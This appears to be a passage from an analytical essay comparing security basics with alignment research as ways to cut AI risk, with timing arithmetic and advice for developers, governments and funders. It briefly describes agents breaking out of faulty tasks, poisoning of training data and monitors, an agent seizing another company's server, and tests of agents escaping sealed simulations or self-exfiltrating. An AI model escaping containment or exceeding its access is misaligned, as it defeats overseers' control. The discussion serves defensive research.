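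A funder can't turn 20 alignment researchers into 20 security engineers by changing a budget. Moving security engineers into alignment research is easier, but it takes them away from ordinary cyber defence, where hospitals and utilities already struggle to hire. Most individuals hardly face this choice, because their skills suit one kind of work much better. Managers at AI developers do face it when they decide whether an experienced engineer repairs a test environment or builds tools for alignment experiments.

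Computing power is easier to shift than staff because the same chips can run agents that search for software flaws or agents that do alignment research. As AI takes over more of both jobs, how computing power is divided between them may matter more than how staff are divided.

Programmes also take different amounts of time to deliver, which matters a lot in a three-year window. Return to the example in which agents are 80% of the risk and alignment removes 41.5 points. Suppose the risk is spread evenly over the three years, and the alignment results arrive only at the end of the second. They then reduce a third of the risk:

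41.5 / 3 ≈ 13.8 points.

Security basics that worked from the first day would remove 16.5 points, so the delay in alignment work would be enough by itself to put the basics ahead again. But risk will probably rise as models become more capable. If 60% of the risk falls in the third year, the late alignment work removes about 25 points and is ahead again.

The assumption that security basics work from the first day is optimistic outside the AI companies. A developer can disconnect a test server today, but a utility may need years to replace control systems that nobody can patch. Researchers can sometimes fix known alignment failures in a few months. Delay is therefore a reason to favor whichever measures in each field are ready now, not a general reason to favor security over alignment.

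### How the two kinds of work help and hinder each other

Strict security can slow alignment research, because researchers need to experiment on the newest models, which most need guarding. If only a few dozen people may access the weights, most of the safety team can't retrain a model or examine its internal activity. Limits on outgoing data make it harder to export results, and approval rules delay each experiment. If a one-day experiment takes a day and a half, a team can run only two thirds as many.

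This burden comes mainly from the upper security levels, not from the basics. Multi-factor login, for example, takes a researcher a few seconds. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a page from Coefficient Giving's series on AI infrastructure, describes company security teams as trying to improve protection without slowing development. A company could exempt safety researchers from some of the rules, but every exemption gives an intruder another account to attack.

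Security can also give alignment researchers more time. If a developer can prevent the theft of a new model, it can delay release while researchers study the model, without worrying that someone else is already running a copy. How much time they gain depends on how soon a rival or an open-weight developer catches up.

Alignment work also depends on security. An intruder who can't copy terabytes of weights out of a data centre may still slip a few corrupted examples into the training data, or tamper with the model that monitors the others. Limits on outgoing traffic don't prevent this, because developers have to bring in huge amounts of outside data. Such sabotage could undo months of alignment work without anybody noticing. Weak isolation can do similar damage by accident, as it did at OpenAI when training rewarded agents for breaking out of faulty tasks.

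Alignment helps security in turn. The most promising way to patch thousands of machines within hours is to use AI agents, which need administrator access to nearly everything. A hospital would be reckless to give that access to an agent that might take over another company's server to finish its job. More trustworthy agents would make fast patching much safer, so some of the benefit counted under security basics in the model may in future depend on alignment.

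### What each view implies

For **developers**, these views differ less in practice than the debate suggests. Basic controls on test environments cost little compared with a developer's revenue, and closing an unnecessary connection doesn't require taking people off alignment research. Developers who think security is the main problem should then add stricter supplier checks and better protection of model weights. Those who expect models to become too capable for security measures to contain should treat isolation as temporary, put more staff and computing into alignment, and be prepared to delay a model when they can't explain its misconduct. A developer that accepts the sceptics' view of secrecy could spend less on hiding research ideas, but would have no reason to relax its control over agents.

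**Governments** have more to gain from security basics, because they run hospitals, regulate utilities and can require whole industries to act. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for weaknesses that AI can now find, and calls for urgent investment. On the resilience view, that money should also cover DNA screening and manual control of essential services. A government that expects agents to pose most of the risk would put more into alignment research and independent testing, and might restrict releases. On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the median expert and the median superforecaster both give a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030.

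**Philanthropic funders** have the least reason to pay for ordinary patching, since even a large grant would add little to a $240 billion market. Specialised security for AI systems, alignment work and neglected biological controls are better uses of their money. A funder that attributes 80% of the risk to agents should lean towards alignment, and one that attributes 30% to them should lean towards security at the developers. Either could split its money between the two without losing much, because both fields are small and the first grants to one probably achieve more than the last grants to the other.

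They could also pay for research to reduce the disagreement. The model's ranking depends heavily on the fraction of agent risk that ordinary controls prevent. Researchers could partly measure this fraction by running the same capable agents in a sealed simulation, adding one control at a time, and counting how often the agents still get out. *Securing AI from exfiltration* proposes a related project, mapping the steps by which a model could copy itself out of a company protected at SL3 or SL4. Repeating such tests with each new generation of models would show how quickly the controls are becoming less effective.
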